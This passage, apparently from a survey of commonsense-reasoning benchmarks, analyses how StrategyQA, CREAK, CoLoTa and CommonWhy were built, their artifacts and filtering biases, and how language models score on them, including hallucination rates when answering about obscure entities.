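Geva and colleagues designed the questions so that a model would have to work out the steps, and at first models did this badly. The team trained BART, a text-generation model, to generate decompositions, which list the steps for answering a question. For a question about whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, BART generated two steps, finding the depth of the sea and then finding how deep a lifeboat can dive. These steps are well formed but don't help answer the question, because lifeboats float.

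A year later, Katz, Geva and Berant (2022) found in *Inferring Implicit Relations in Complex Questions with Language Models* that GPT-3 was much better at this part. They reduced each retrieval step to a pair of something the question mentions and what one needs to know about it. One StrategyQA question asks whether the 40th president of the United States forwarded lolcats (captioned pictures of cats) to his friends. The pairs are the president with his year of death, and lolcats with the year they were created.

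After seeing 16 solved examples, GPT-3 recovered 53% of the information that people had listed as necessary to answer StrategyQA questions. It recovered 32% when it saw only the things mentioned in a question and not the question itself, so it was using the question to plan and not just guessing from common associations, such as presidents with dates. The 53% may understate its performance, because people sometimes solve the same question in different ways.

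Yet GPT-3's accuracy on StrategyQA stayed about the same when Katz and colleagues gave it the plan, as human-written pairs, along with the question. How well it worked out the pairs for a question also had almost no correlation with whether it answered correctly. They conclude that the difficulty lies at least partly in recalling the facts and reasoning with them. The test set had only 100 questions from StrategyQA, so they could have missed a small benefit. Larger models did later gain from writing out their steps.

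This suggests that when GPT-3 got a StrategyQA question wrong, it had often still identified which facts were needed. For example, it may have identified the dates of Reagan's death and the first lolcats as relevant, but had one date wrong or compared them badly.

### Should models help decide which questions stay?

A benchmark that keeps only the questions certain models fail may end up measuring those models' weaknesses. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argue that this kind of selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for a useful benchmark. A new model can score higher than the model used for filtering by making different mistakes rather than fewer. For example, if RoBERTa could answer a question about mollusks, the filter may have removed it, and a newer model that would get it wrong loses no points. The filter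 may also remove most of the questions that need a skill RoBERTa already had, and the benchmark then hardly tests that skill in other models.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing datasets, including SocialIQA, with each of 18 models in turn, then tested all 18 on the remaining items. Filtering with a stronger model generally made the items harder for every model, which suggests that much of the added difficulty is real. But almost every model dropped in the rankings when a copy of itself had done the filtering, and none rose. In the two datasets where they could check, people also disagreed more often about the labels of the remaining items. Some of the difficulty therefore came from ambiguous or mislabeled items.

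Phang and colleagues filtered finished datasets, whereas StrategyQA's writers tried to fool the models as they wrote. There is less evidence on this second method, but it is similar. On two parts of ANLI, a dataset that people wrote to fool RoBERTa-large, most models scored around chance and RoBERTa-large scored well below it.

The bias against the filtering models is partly arithmetic, like the 42% in the coin-flip example. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that when a panel of models votes on which questions to drop for being too easy, a model's own vote can never raise its score on the questions that remain. The size of the loss depends on the size of the panel. On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, voting lowered a model's score by about 4 points in a panel of eight and 0.4 points in a panel of 96. Models that had not voted also lost about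 0.7 points when half of an eight-model panel came from their family, compared with a more varied panel.

StrategyQA's panel was a small set of RoBERTa models, and the model in the first tests was another RoBERTa with much of the same training. Its score of 63.6% therefore probably somewhat understates how well RoBERTa could answer strategy questions in general, and the 23-point gap between it and the researchers is probably somewhat too wide. Li's figures can't be used to estimate the size of these errors because they come from programming tasks with a different voting rule. Later models from other families should be less affected.

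Geva and colleagues accepted this because they wanted questions that were hard for current models and wanted to stop writers from falling into patterns. The retrained group serves the second purpose. If a writer discovers that questions with a certain phrase get past the fixed models, and the answer is usually "no", the retrained models can learn to connect the phrase with "no" and start rejecting those questions. The finished dataset has little repetition. Its most frequent three-word sequence appears in about 1% of questions, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA, an earlier multi-step dataset. The short prompts and the steady supply of new writers probably also helped reduce repetition.

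They also had earlier evidence that people ask different questions when trying to fool a model. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) paid workers to write 36,000 questions about short passages, trying to make a model answer wrongly. They used three models of increasing strength. The questions were more varied than those written without a model, drew more on background knowledge and were harder to answer by finding a matching sentence. But other people also did worse on questions written against stronger models. The overlap between their answers and the correct ones, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 78.5 on questions written against the weakest model to 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa, even after Bartolo and colleagues removed questions that none of three checkers could answer.

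CREAK has no such filter, partly because Onoe and colleagues wanted claims like those workers naturally write. StrategyQA's retrained group of models is easier to defend than its fixed group because it targets artifacts. The fixed group removes questions just because RoBERTa can answer them, and including models from several families would have made it less one-sided.

*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting examples meant to fool models, recommends using the best available models with a wide range of strengths, and testing on ordinary data as well as on data collected this way. StrategyQA allows something like the test on ordinary data, because the team released the rejected questions. A model that beats RoBERTa on the accepted questions but does poorly on the rejected ones is making different mistakes from RoBERTa, as Bowman and Dahl feared. The comparison would be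 rough, since the decomposers, who caught 55 wrong answers among the accepted questions, never saw the rejected ones.

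## CREAK: true and false claims about known entities

CREAK takes its subjects from the same list as StrategyQA, but its items are claims to judge true or false instead of questions. Onoe and colleagues collected about 13,000 claims, more than four times the number of questions in StrategyQA. They could collect this many partly because nobody had to write out the reasoning steps or attach evidence. The claims average about ten words, and half of them are true.

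The claim that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick has the label "true". Its unstated rule has the same form as the one behind the Aristotle question:

good_at(A, S) ⇒ can_teach(A, S)

Here A is Harry Potter and S is broomstick flying. He is good at it, since he plays Quidditch, a sport played on flying broomsticks. The rule has exceptions, because some excellent athletes are poor teachers, but it is good enough for a claim about what he *can* do.

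False claims can also combine a fact with common sense. One example is the claim that a person can drive from La Jolla to New York City in less than two hours. To see that this is false, a reader needs to know that La Jolla is in California and use common sense: even a plane takes about five hours to cross the country, so a car must take far longer.

### How workers wrote the claims

The team started with Geva and colleagues' list of popular Wikipedia pages and adjusted it by hand, partly to avoid having too many places. This left about 6,400 entities. A worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw five of them, each with a short description, and chose one. The worker then wrote a true claim and a false claim about it, with a reason for each. Workers earned $0.60 per pair of claims. The whole dataset cost roughly $4,000, or about $0.31 per claim, compared with $4 per StrategyQA example.

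CREAK's workers had no article to copy from, a major difference from FEVER, a large fact-checking dataset. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes FEVER as made by modifying Wikipedia sentences. CREAK's workers were asked to write claims that they or their friends could probably confirm without looking them up. They also had to use action verbs instead of "is", which ruled out definitions such as "The Police is a best-selling band". About 58% of FEVER's claims contain "is", "are", "was" or "were", including the claim that Benjamin Franklin was a person.

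False claims had to be plausible. The instructions gave as a bad example the claim that The Police are older than the universe, and as a good one the claim that the members of The Police can make lawful arrests, which is false because The Police are a rock group. At least one worker wrote a very similar claim, found in Onoe and colleagues' training data, that the singer Lauryn Hill separates two valleys. The worker's reason was that she is "actually a person and not a mountain". Sample answers probably influenced SNLI's writers too. Claims like the one about Hill mostly test whether a model knows what a name refers to, and require little other reasoning.

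Each claim's label is the one its writer intended, and no second group of workers checked it. Instead, the researchers read every development and test claim and removed about 18%. Some were subjective ("Green Day radiates a folksy vibe"), some ambiguous ("It is very fun to be audited"), and others absurd, such as the claim that a goose is an alligator. Some vague claims remained, and CoLoTa later used some of these in rewritten form.

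The training claims did not go through this review. If 18% of the 10,176 had similar faults, that would be about 1,800 claims. Most would be vague rather than mislabeled, but Onoe and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong.

For CREAK, 531 people wrote the training claims and 153 others wrote the development and test claims. No worker could write more than 7% of any set, whereas ten people wrote most of CommonsenseQA. The training entities differ from those in the other two sets, so a model can't do well just by learning that, for example, claims about George Orwell tend to be true. Unlike StrategyQA's team, CREAK's team didn't use a model to reject easy claims.

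### Why the entities are well known

StrategyQA's list contained only popular pages, and letting workers choose one entity from each set of five pushed the data further towards familiar entities.

This choice has a larger effect than it may seem. Suppose a worker knows 30% of the entities on the list well enough to write about them. If the worker had to write about one random entity, it would be a familiar one 30% of the time. With five random entities to choose from, the chance that at least one is familiar is:

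1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 83%

A worker who always picks a familiar entity when there is one would therefore write about familiar entities 83% of the time. The finished dataset covers only about 2,700 of the 6,400 entities. For the training data, workers most often chose sloths, giraffes, George Orwell, the rapper 50 Cent and the toy company Mattel.

Workers write better claims when they can choose entities they know. Choosing familiar entities also makes missing facts less of a problem for models, because there is plenty of text about well-known entities such as George Orwell. But as a result, CREAK provides little evidence about how models handle obscure entities. The researchers divided the development claims into four groups by the entity's Wikipedia page views, and RoBERTa-large did about equally well on all four. They note that this is partly because even the least viewed entities came from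 a list of popular ones.

About 20% of the entities on CREAK's list are general things, such as sloths and giraffes, or abstract ideas, such as freedom of speech. These would suit a concept-based dataset, but CREAK is mainly entity-based.

### How many claims need both facts and common sense?

Onoe and colleagues sorted 100 random claims from the development and test sets by what a person needs in order to judge whether they are true. "Retrieval" here means looking up or remembering a fact about the entity.

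| What the claim needs | Share | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 18% | J. P. Morgan restored the US Treasury surplus | François Mitterrand became a Texas senator in 2001 |
| Common sense only | 28% | Harry Potter can teach broomstick flying | Other animals hunt grizzly bears |
| Both | 54% | Earth's atmosphere includes many types of gases | La Jolla to New York takes under two hours by car |

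Therefore, 54% of the 100 sampled claims fit the dataset's stated purpose of combining the two, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points.

The categories are also hard to apply. The Harry Potter claim is the paper's main example of combining a fact with common sense, yet the researchers list it under common sense only, presumably because they thought everyone knows Harry Potter can fly on a broomstick. They list the claim about the atmosphere under "both", although its fact is at least as widely known. Onoe and colleagues say the distinctions are somewhat subjective and depend on what the reader already knows. The categories also don't show whether a model has the necessary fact, which is what matters when testing a model.

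Words such as "always", "rarely" and "enough" are also more common in CREAK than in FEVER, appearing in 18% of claims compared with 5%. These words often determine the label. For example, "Many business owners rely on WordPress to create their websites" is true, but it would be false with "all" in place of "many".

### Testing single words for artifacts

To look for artifacts, Onoe and colleagues tested every word in the training data. Half of the claims are true, so a word that gives nothing away should appear in true claims about half the time. If n claims contain the word and k of them have a particular label, the test computes:

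p̂ = k / n

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.25 / n)

Here p̂ is the observed share, and z measures how far it is from one half relative to the variation expected by chance. For example, if a word appears in 100 claims and 70 of them are true, p̂ is 0.7, the square root is 0.05, and z is 0.2 / 0.05 = 4.

A z of 4 or more would occur by chance only about three times in 100,000. But the team tested about 13,000 words, and an ordinary 1% threshold would flag more than a hundred of them by chance. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. This lowers it to 0.01 / 13,000, or less than one in a million, so a word is flagged only if its z exceeds about 4.8. The word in the example would not be flagged, but it would be if 75 of its 100 claims were true, since z would then be 5.

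The test flagged 14 words in CREAK and 28 in FEVER. In CREAK, "and", "many" and "several" are associated with true claims, while "not" and "only" are associated with false ones. Some of these associations are probably hard to avoid, because it is easy to write a true claim with "many" or a false one with "only", such as the claim that only trumpet players can perform a solo.

A flagged word may predict the label only weakly. "And" appears in so many training claims (1,973) that the test would flag it if just 55.5% of them were true. The test can't flag a word that appears in fewer than 24 claims, even if all of them are true. It also can't detect a phrase that predicts the label when its individual words don't.

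The difference between 14 flagged words in CREAK and 28 in FEVER is weaker evidence than it appears, because the number of flagged words depends on the amount of data. With ten times as many claims and the same imbalance, a word's z-statistic is about three times as large. FEVER has about ten times as many training claims as CREAK, so the comparison is fair only if the team counted similar numbers of claims from each.

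A simple classifier that uses only which words a claim contains is a better guide to the total effect of individual words. Trained on CREAK, it scored 60.3% on the test set, about nine points better than always giving the more common label. Individual words therefore help somewhat, but the best models in the first tests scored about 25 points higher than this classifier.

### The contrast set

Like CommonsenseQA 2.0, CREAK comes with a contrast set, which pairs each true claim with a nearly identical false one. For example, it is true that U.S. Route 1 connects New York to Florida, but false that it connects New York to California. Another pair contrasts the true claim that the Beatles released their first album on vinyl with the false claim that they released it on Spotify. In a subtler pair, it is true that koi "can cost" hundreds of dollars, but false that they "typically" do.

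The method comes from Gardner et al. (2020). In one of their examples, a true description of a picture of two chow dogs becomes false if "two" changes to "three" or "dogs" to "cats". A model that ignores the change gives the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and scores 50%.

The first version of the CREAK paper describes a contrast set of 200 claims, in 100 pairs. Onoe and colleagues enlarged the set to 500 claims in November 2021. Qin and colleagues count 250 true and 250 false claims about 226 entities in this final set.

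Published scores still come from both versions of the contrast set. The University of Texas at Austin's *Leaderboards* page, which the dataset's creators run, lists RoBERTa-large at 61.5% and the top system, RACo-Large, at 74.4%. These scores are in the same column but are for different sets of claims. RoBERTa-large's score is 123 right answers out of 200, since 61.5% of 500 would be 307.5. RACo-Large's is 372 out of 500, since 74.4% of 200 would be 148.8.

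### First results

These are the main 2021 results, all with the 200-claim contrast set. T5-3B, a Google model, has about eight times as many parameters as RoBERTa-large.

| Model | Training data | Wikipedia passages | Development | Test | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the more common label | none | no | 51.6% | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | FEVER | no | 69.6% | 70.2% | 59.0% |
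| T5-3B | FEVER | no | 72.9% | 76.7% | 61.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | CREAK | no | 72.2% | 71.6% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | CREAK | no | 80.6% | 80.3% | 61.5% |
| T5-3B | CREAK | no | 85.6% | 85.1% | 70.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | CREAK | yes | 84.0% | 84.3% | 70.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | FEVER, then CREAK | yes | 88.7% | 86.8% | 72.0% |
| People (majority vote) | | | 99.0% | | 99.0% |

RoBERTa-large scored ten points higher on the test set after training on CREAK than after training on FEVER, although the FEVER training set had ten times as many claims. Training on two other fact-checking datasets, FaVIQ and FoolMeTwice, led to even lower test scores, between 48% and 58%. Onoe and colleagues think this is because judging those datasets' claims depends more on finding a particular passage. Some of the advantage of training on CREAK may come from learning how its workers write, but this effect is limited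 because different workers wrote the test claims.

Larger models did better, and the difference between RoBERTa-large and T5-3B was greater on the contrast set than on the test set. T5-3B's 70% accuracy on the contrast set means that it got both claims right in at least 40% of the pairs. With a smaller share, its accuracy would have been below 70% even if it had got one claim right in all the remaining pairs.

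The paper reports that the largest model trails people by about 10 points on the development set and 27 on the contrast set. But these gaps match the scores of RoBERTa-large with Wikipedia passages. T5-3B, the largest model tested, trails people by about 13 and 29 points.

The 99% human figure is for a majority vote among the researchers themselves, who judged 100 of the development claims after removing unclear claims from the set. Individually, they averaged 96.3%. On the contrast set, three of them judged claims they had not written and averaged 92.2%. The best model was about 8 points below the individual average on the development set and about 20 points below it on the contrast set.

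### Does testing without retrieval isolate common sense?

Onoe and colleagues treat closed-book testing as the standard test, meaning that the model sees only the claim. They argue that people can often judge these claims with very basic knowledge of the entity, which a pretrained model should have learned from its training text. On this view, closed-book testing measures common sense separately from the quality of a search system. This separation is attractive because a search system may not help the model at all, as happened with StrategyQA.

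Closed-book testing removes search errors, but it isolates common sense only if the model already knows the facts. When the researchers checked the claims, even they could confidently judge only about 30% to 50% of them without searching the web.

Onoe and colleagues' results also suggest that missing facts mattered. Adding three Wikipedia passages to each claim raised RoBERTa-large's score by 4 points on the test set and 8.5 on the contrast set. They take larger models' better scores on the contrast set as a sign that more knowledge of entities is key to doing well.

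Part of the score, however, does not depend on the entity. When the team removed the entities' names from the claims and retrained RoBERTa-large, the model still scored 67.3% on the test set, keeping more than half of its margin over always giving the more common label. It may have used word patterns or common sense about what is generally likely. On the contrast set it scored only 52%, but removing names can make the two claims in a pair identical, as with the Route 1 claims, which necessarily pushes the score toward chance.

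Later systems suggest that models also lacked general knowledge. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Retrieval Augmentation for Commonsense Reasoning*, had a model retrieve statements from a collection of 20 million, drawn from sources such as ATOMIC, Open Mind Common Sense and the web. Many were ordinary observations, such as that a goat has four legs. This raised the accuracy of T5-large, which is smaller than T5-3B, from 77.3% to 84.2%. The statements may also have supplied some facts about entities, but a collection of everyday knowledge probably contains few of them. A version of their system, RACo, tops the leaderboard, although the leaderboard is meant only for closed-book methods.

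*Decker* (Zou, Zhang and Zhao, 2023) combined a knowledge graph with written facts and reached 88.4% on the test set and 79.2% on the contrast set. More recently, Qin and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, without fine-tuning it on CREAK. It scored 81.0% when asked directly and 92.0% with their best retrieval method, which rewrites a claim as a relation between two things and then searches for evidence about that relation. With a simpler search using the claim's original wording, it scored 74.5%, below its score without retrieval. The three GPT-4o-mini scores are consistent with a sample of only 137 claims, in which case the 11-point improvement is 15 more right answers.

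A closed-book score on CREAK is therefore best understood as measuring stored facts and common sense together. One way to separate them is to give the model the right facts and see whether it still makes mistakes, as Geva and colleagues did with StrategyQA's paragraphs. CREAK has no such paragraphs, and the workers' reasons can't replace them because they often give away the answer, as the one about Lauryn Hill does. Researchers could instead test a model on the facts first, such as which state La Jolla is in, and then score it only on claims whose facts it got right.

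## CoLoTa: the same reasoning with obscure entities

CREAK's entities come from a list of popular Wikipedia pages, so a model can score well on it while knowing almost nothing about obscure people and places. *CoLoTa* (2025), short for "Commonsense reasoning over Long-Tail entities", presents a dataset that reuses the reasoning in StrategyQA questions and CREAK claims but replaces their famous entities with obscure ones. "Long-tail" refers to the large number of entities that each get little attention.

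CoLoTa examines whether good scores on the older datasets come from reasoning or from familiarity with well-known entities. A model that correctly answers that Aristotle did not use a laptop may have compared two dates, or it may just be drawing on the many texts that place him in the ancient world. If it applies the rule that people cannot use things invented after their death, it should be able to apply that rule to someone hardly anyone has heard of.

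It can do so only if it knows when that person died. A lower score on obscure entities could therefore mean that the model's reasoning depended on familiar names, or that the reasoning works but the model lacks the facts. Accuracy alone can't distinguish between these explanations, so the team also scored the facts and the inferences in the models' written answers.

### How the team replaced the entities

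CoLoTa takes its facts from Wikidata, which stores facts about each entity as triples. For example, (Kelidar, genre, novel) means that the Iranian book *Kelidar* is a novel. CoLoTa treats an entity with few triples as obscure.

The dataset took four steps to build:

1. Select StrategyQA questions and CREAK claims whose necessary facts are in Wikidata.
2. Replace the famous entity with one that has similar properties but far fewer triples. If the rule depends on when someone died, for example, the new person needs a recorded date of death.
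3. Repair the wording so that the new item makes sense.
4. Write down the general rule, the facts it needs and the steps that lead to the label.

CoLoTa has 3,300 items, split evenly between yes/no questions and true/false claims. It also lists the skills an item requires, such as geography or reasoning about time.

The number of triples is a rough measure of obscurity. Volunteers and automated programs add them, so the length of a record depends partly on who took an interest in its subject. One CoLoTa question is "Are any of Mahmoud Dowlatabadi's works in the genre of The Makioka Sisters?" Dowlatabadi, who wrote *Kelidar*, is among Iran's best-known novelists and is a long-tail entity mainly to people who write in English.

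The annotations serve a similar purpose to StrategyQA's decompositions and paragraphs, but a triple is more exact evidence than a paragraph. They also make CoLoTa useful for testing systems that answer questions from a knowledge graph. *ARK-V1* (Klein and Ohnemus, 2025) points out that in most datasets for such systems, the graph contains everything needed for the answer. In CoLoTa, the graph contains the facts but not the common sense that the answer also requires.

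CoLoTa has no official split into training and test data, so it suits prompting better than fine-tuning. Researchers still use it in training experiments, for example in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026).

### The taxi question

One of the original questions is about taking a taxi from Tokyo to the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The museum is in New York, and nobody can drive there from Japan, so the answer is "no". The unstated rule is that a taxi can take a passenger from A to B only if a road connects them:

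no_road(A, B) ⇒ no_taxi(A, B)

In CoLoTa's version, the trip starts in Victor Povzner's hometown and ends at the Jamjuree Art Gallery. Povzner's hometown is Vaughan, Canada, and the gallery is in Bangkok. The Pacific lies between them, so the answer is still "no" for the same reason.

The new question is hardly more difficult than the old one for a person with access to Wikidata, who can look up the two places and see that an ocean separates them. A model working from memory must already have learned where Povzner comes from and where the gallery is, and its training text may mention either fact only once or twice, if at all.

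### What the team measured

The models could answer "I don't know", so the team needed two basic measures:

accuracy = correct answers / all items

answer rate = definite answers / all items

A definite answer is yes or no for a question and true or false for a claim. The accuracy score counts "I don't know" as wrong, so a model that often declines to answer can score below the 50% chance level.

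The other two measures evaluate the model's explanation. FActScore, originally designed for longer texts such as biographies, splits the explanation into individual facts and calculates the share that a trusted source supports. The reasoning score is the share of the explanation's inferences that are valid.

Whether a model answers correctly despite a false fact is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a model answering the taxi question correctly places the gallery in Bangkok but wrongly places Povzner's hometown in Montreal, and concludes that no taxi could make the trip. Its FActScore is 0.5 because one of its two facts is right, and its reasoning score is 1 because its inference is valid. Its answer, "no", counts as correct. If it had correctly placed the hometown in Vaughan but wrongly placed the gallery in neighboring Toronto, it would get the same two scores but answer "yes", which is wrong.

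### How far the scores fell

The strongest model in the first tests was o1, which OpenAI released in 2024 and trained to reason at length before answering. Without solved examples in its prompt, o1 scored 88% on the original questions and 67% on CoLoTa's versions. On claims, it fell from 93% to 71%. Guessing would score 50%, so o1 lost more than half of its margin over guessing in both cases. With 1,650 items, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so random variation cannot explain drops this large.

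Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, fell from 84% to 42% on claims. Some of the drop comes from claims it declined to judge, so a score below 50% does not necessarily mean that it reasoned worse than random guessing. For example, a model that judged 84% of the claims and got half of those right would also score 42%.

The stronger models rarely declined to answer. Klein and Ohnemus cite an answer rate of 97% for o1 on CoLoTa's questions, which is at most three points lower than its rate on the original questions. With two solved examples in the prompt, o1 answered 94% of the questions and scored 68%, so the examples slightly lowered its answer rate and barely improved its accuracy.

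Dividing accuracy by answer rate gives the share of definite answers that were correct:

without examples: 67 / 97 ≈ 69%

with two examples: 68 / 94 ≈ 72%

Klein and Ohnemus report these figures as 65% and 64%, apparently because they multiplied the two numbers instead of dividing. The corrected figures show that nearly a third of o1's definite answers about obscure entities were wrong. A person who had never heard of Victor Povzner would be unlikely to answer without looking him up.

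### Is obscurity the only difference?

Many pairs of items differ in more than how well known the entity is, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of obscurity.

The taxi question is an example. The original names a city, Tokyo, while the new version names a person, so the model must first find the city. This extra step would make the question harder even if Povzner were famous. It was avoidable, since Moradi Kalarde and colleagues quote a version of the item that names Vaughan directly. Another CoLoTa question also requires the model to find a city first, because it asks whether the city where Francesco Renzi was born has a name that is also common for people.

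Some original items named no particular entity, and the new versions added one. In those pairs, the team compared an item that needed only general knowledge with one that also needed facts about an individual. This comparison helps show how much such facts matter, but not how much the entity's fame matters. In other pairs, the team changed more than the name when repairing the sentence.

The models, which date from 2024, may also have memorized some of the original answers during training, because StrategyQA and CREAK had been on the web since 2021 with most of their labels. CoLoTa's items could not have been in the training data. Memorized answers would raise the scores on the originals and widen the gap with CoLoTa, even if the entities' fame made no difference to the reasoning.

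The factuality scores still support the team's explanation, because o1's facts got worse by more than its inferences did. Its FActScore on claims was 0.36 lower for CoLoTa's items than for the originals, three times the 0.12 drop in its reasoning score. (*CoLoTa* prints these differences as 0.26 and 0.22, which do not match the scores in the same table.)

Changes in wording would not normally cause a model to invent a birthplace. An added step could lower FActScore by giving the model one more fact to get wrong, but this effect is too small to explain the result. If an item went from needing two facts to needing three, and the model got only the new fact wrong, its FActScore would fall from 1 to 0.67, a drop of 0.33. The average drop was larger than that, and only some of the items gained a step.

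Obscurity is therefore probably the main cause of the lower scores, but the 21 and 22 points that o1 lost are only a rough measure of its effect. A more precise estimate requires applying the same rules to both common and rare entities, which Toroghi and colleagues later did in CommonWhy.

On obscure entities, o1's reasoning score fell much less than its FActScore. If o1 had learned only to repeat familiar conclusions about familiar entities, its reasoning score should have collapsed too. The smaller drop suggests that o1 often applied a sensible rule to false information about people like Povzner.

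### What happens when models can look up the facts

Klein and Ohnemus built ARK-V1, a system that lets a language model explore a knowledge graph one step at a time, and tested it on 200 of CoLoTa's questions. The model picks an entity, sees its relations and chooses one. It then reads the matching triples, writes down what follows from them and decides whether to continue. At the end it answers true, false or "None", which means it could not determine the answer.

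The table compares some of the results with o1's scores when it answered from memory. The first three ARK-V1 models and the much smaller Qwen3-8B are from 2025.

| Model | Source of facts | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, no examples | Memory | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| o1, two examples | Memory | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Wikidata | 73.5% | 3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | Wikidata | 73% | 4% | 23% |
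| Qwen3-30B | Wikidata | 74% | 5.5% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Wikidata | 48.5% | 10.5% | 41% |

The share of correct answers rose only slightly, but wrong answers almost disappeared for the larger models. When Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a definite answer, it was right 96% of the time.

The models' accuracy scores are hard to compare because o1 answered nearly every question and the others did not. One fix is to give each unanswered question half a point, the average score for a coin flip. This gives o1 about 69% without examples and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 85%, close to o1's 88% on the original questions with famous entities. Access to the facts therefore seems to recover most of the accuracy lost on obscure entities.

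This comparison is rough because the models differ, newer ones may know more to begin with, and 200 questions leave a margin of error of about six points. The 96% may also overstate Gemini's reasoning ability, since the questions it left unanswered may be the ones that need the most difficult reasoning. Qwen3-8B did poorly with access to the same graph, which shows that having the facts available is not enough to answer the questions reliably.

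The remaining mistakes have several causes. One is a failure of common sense, as in the question about Francesco Renzi. He was born in Florence, which is also a woman's name, but Wikidata's record of the city does not include this. Most of the models got the question wrong, apparently because they relied on the graph and did not use what they had almost certainly learned about the name in training.

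Klein and Ohnemus attribute the errors on the Dowlatabadi question to conflicting evidence. Wikidata lists *Kelidar* as a novel, like *The Makioka Sisters*, but it also gives Dowlatabadi's own genre as "short story". GPT-5 Mini and three other models wrongly concluded from the "short story" entry that none of his works were in the same genre as *The Makioka Sisters*. The triples don't really conflict, though, since a writer can produce both novels and short stories.

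Some questions are ambiguous. One asks whether Maria de Ventadorn, who lived in the 12th century, could have spoken to someone 100 miles away. The label is "false" because there were no telephones. Two models answered "true" because she could have sent a messenger, and another took the question to be about whether someone that far away would share her language. More information about Maria de Ventadorn would not settle which reading is right.

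Klein and Ohnemus also ran the three smaller Qwen models 30 times each, with some randomness in how they generated text, to see how often they changed their answers. They calculated a reliability score for each question:

reliability = 1 − H / log₂ 3

H is the entropy of the answers, which measures how evenly they are spread over true, false and "None". The score is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if it gives each answer equally often. Qwen3-8B averaged 0.52 and Qwen3-30B averaged 0.65. These scores make the models seem less consistent than they are, since a model that answers "true" 27 times and "None" three times scores only 0.70. Still, accuracy measured from a single run is uncertain. Qwen3-30B's accuracy was 74% in the single run shown in the table and averaged 70% over the 30 runs.

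### Do current models still guess?

The models that answered from memory in CoLoTa's tests date from 2024, and their tendency to answer rather than say "I don't know" may have come partly from how developers scored them. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests language models, argues that scoring without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models, and the companies that train them, to attempt every question. CoLoTa's accuracy score has the same flaw, because a coin flip earns half a point on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, but the answer rate at least makes the guessing visible.

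Artificial Analysis built a test that takes guessing into account. As Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe it, an automated system wrote 6,000 questions from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The main score subtracts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines as:

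hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out correct answers, so it measures the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly. Applied to o1's results on CoLoTa's questions, it gives 30 / 33, or about 91%. This figure is not directly comparable with the company's figures, because o1 had only two possible answers and some of its mistakes were errors of reasoning.

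Current models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports November rates of 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

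A model can answer many questions correctly and still have a high rate. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon got 58% right, so its 11% rate means it answered about 5% of all questions wrong and gave no full answer to the other 37%. Claude Opus 5.5's rate and overall score imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong, so it gave more correct answers than Carbon but also more than three times as many wrong ones.

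The rates haven't fallen steadily either. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate dropped from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra had a worse rate of 59%.

These figures count every wrong answer as a guess, although a model may be confident of something false. Even so, the gap between 4% and 59% suggests that answering without knowing is avoidable and depends heavily on how a company trains its models. It also makes any new CoLoTa results harder to interpret. A model as cautious as Gemini 4 Argon could score lower than one with the same knowledge that guesses freely, because about half of the guesses on yes/no questions would be right.

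## CommonWhy: explaining a fact about a particular entity

CommonWhy contains 15,000 why-questions, including the earlier example of why Katarina Barley would not need a visa for the 2024 Champions League final. The model has to write an explanation, so a model that guesses gets almost no items right, compared with about half in the other entity-based datasets.

Asked whether Barley needed a visa, a model could answer "no" from a vague impression that European politicians travel freely. To explain why she doesn't need one, it has to connect her German citizenship, the match's location in London and British entry rules. The explanation shows which facts and rule the model used. However, the why-question also reveals that Barley needs no visa, which the model would otherwise have had to work out.

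### From the effect back to the cause

Abductive reasoning means starting from something observed and inferring what would explain it. The visa rule shows how this differs from the reasoning in the other entity-based datasets:

citizen(A, C) and takes_place_in(B, D) and visa_free(C, D) ⇒ no_visa(A, B)

To answer a StrategyQA question, a model finds facts and draws a conclusion from them, whereas in CommonWhy it is given the conclusion and looks for facts that would lead to it. The result is a plausible explanation rather than a proof, because the same effect can have other causes. For example, diplomatic status or British citizenship would also exempt Barley from the visa requirement.

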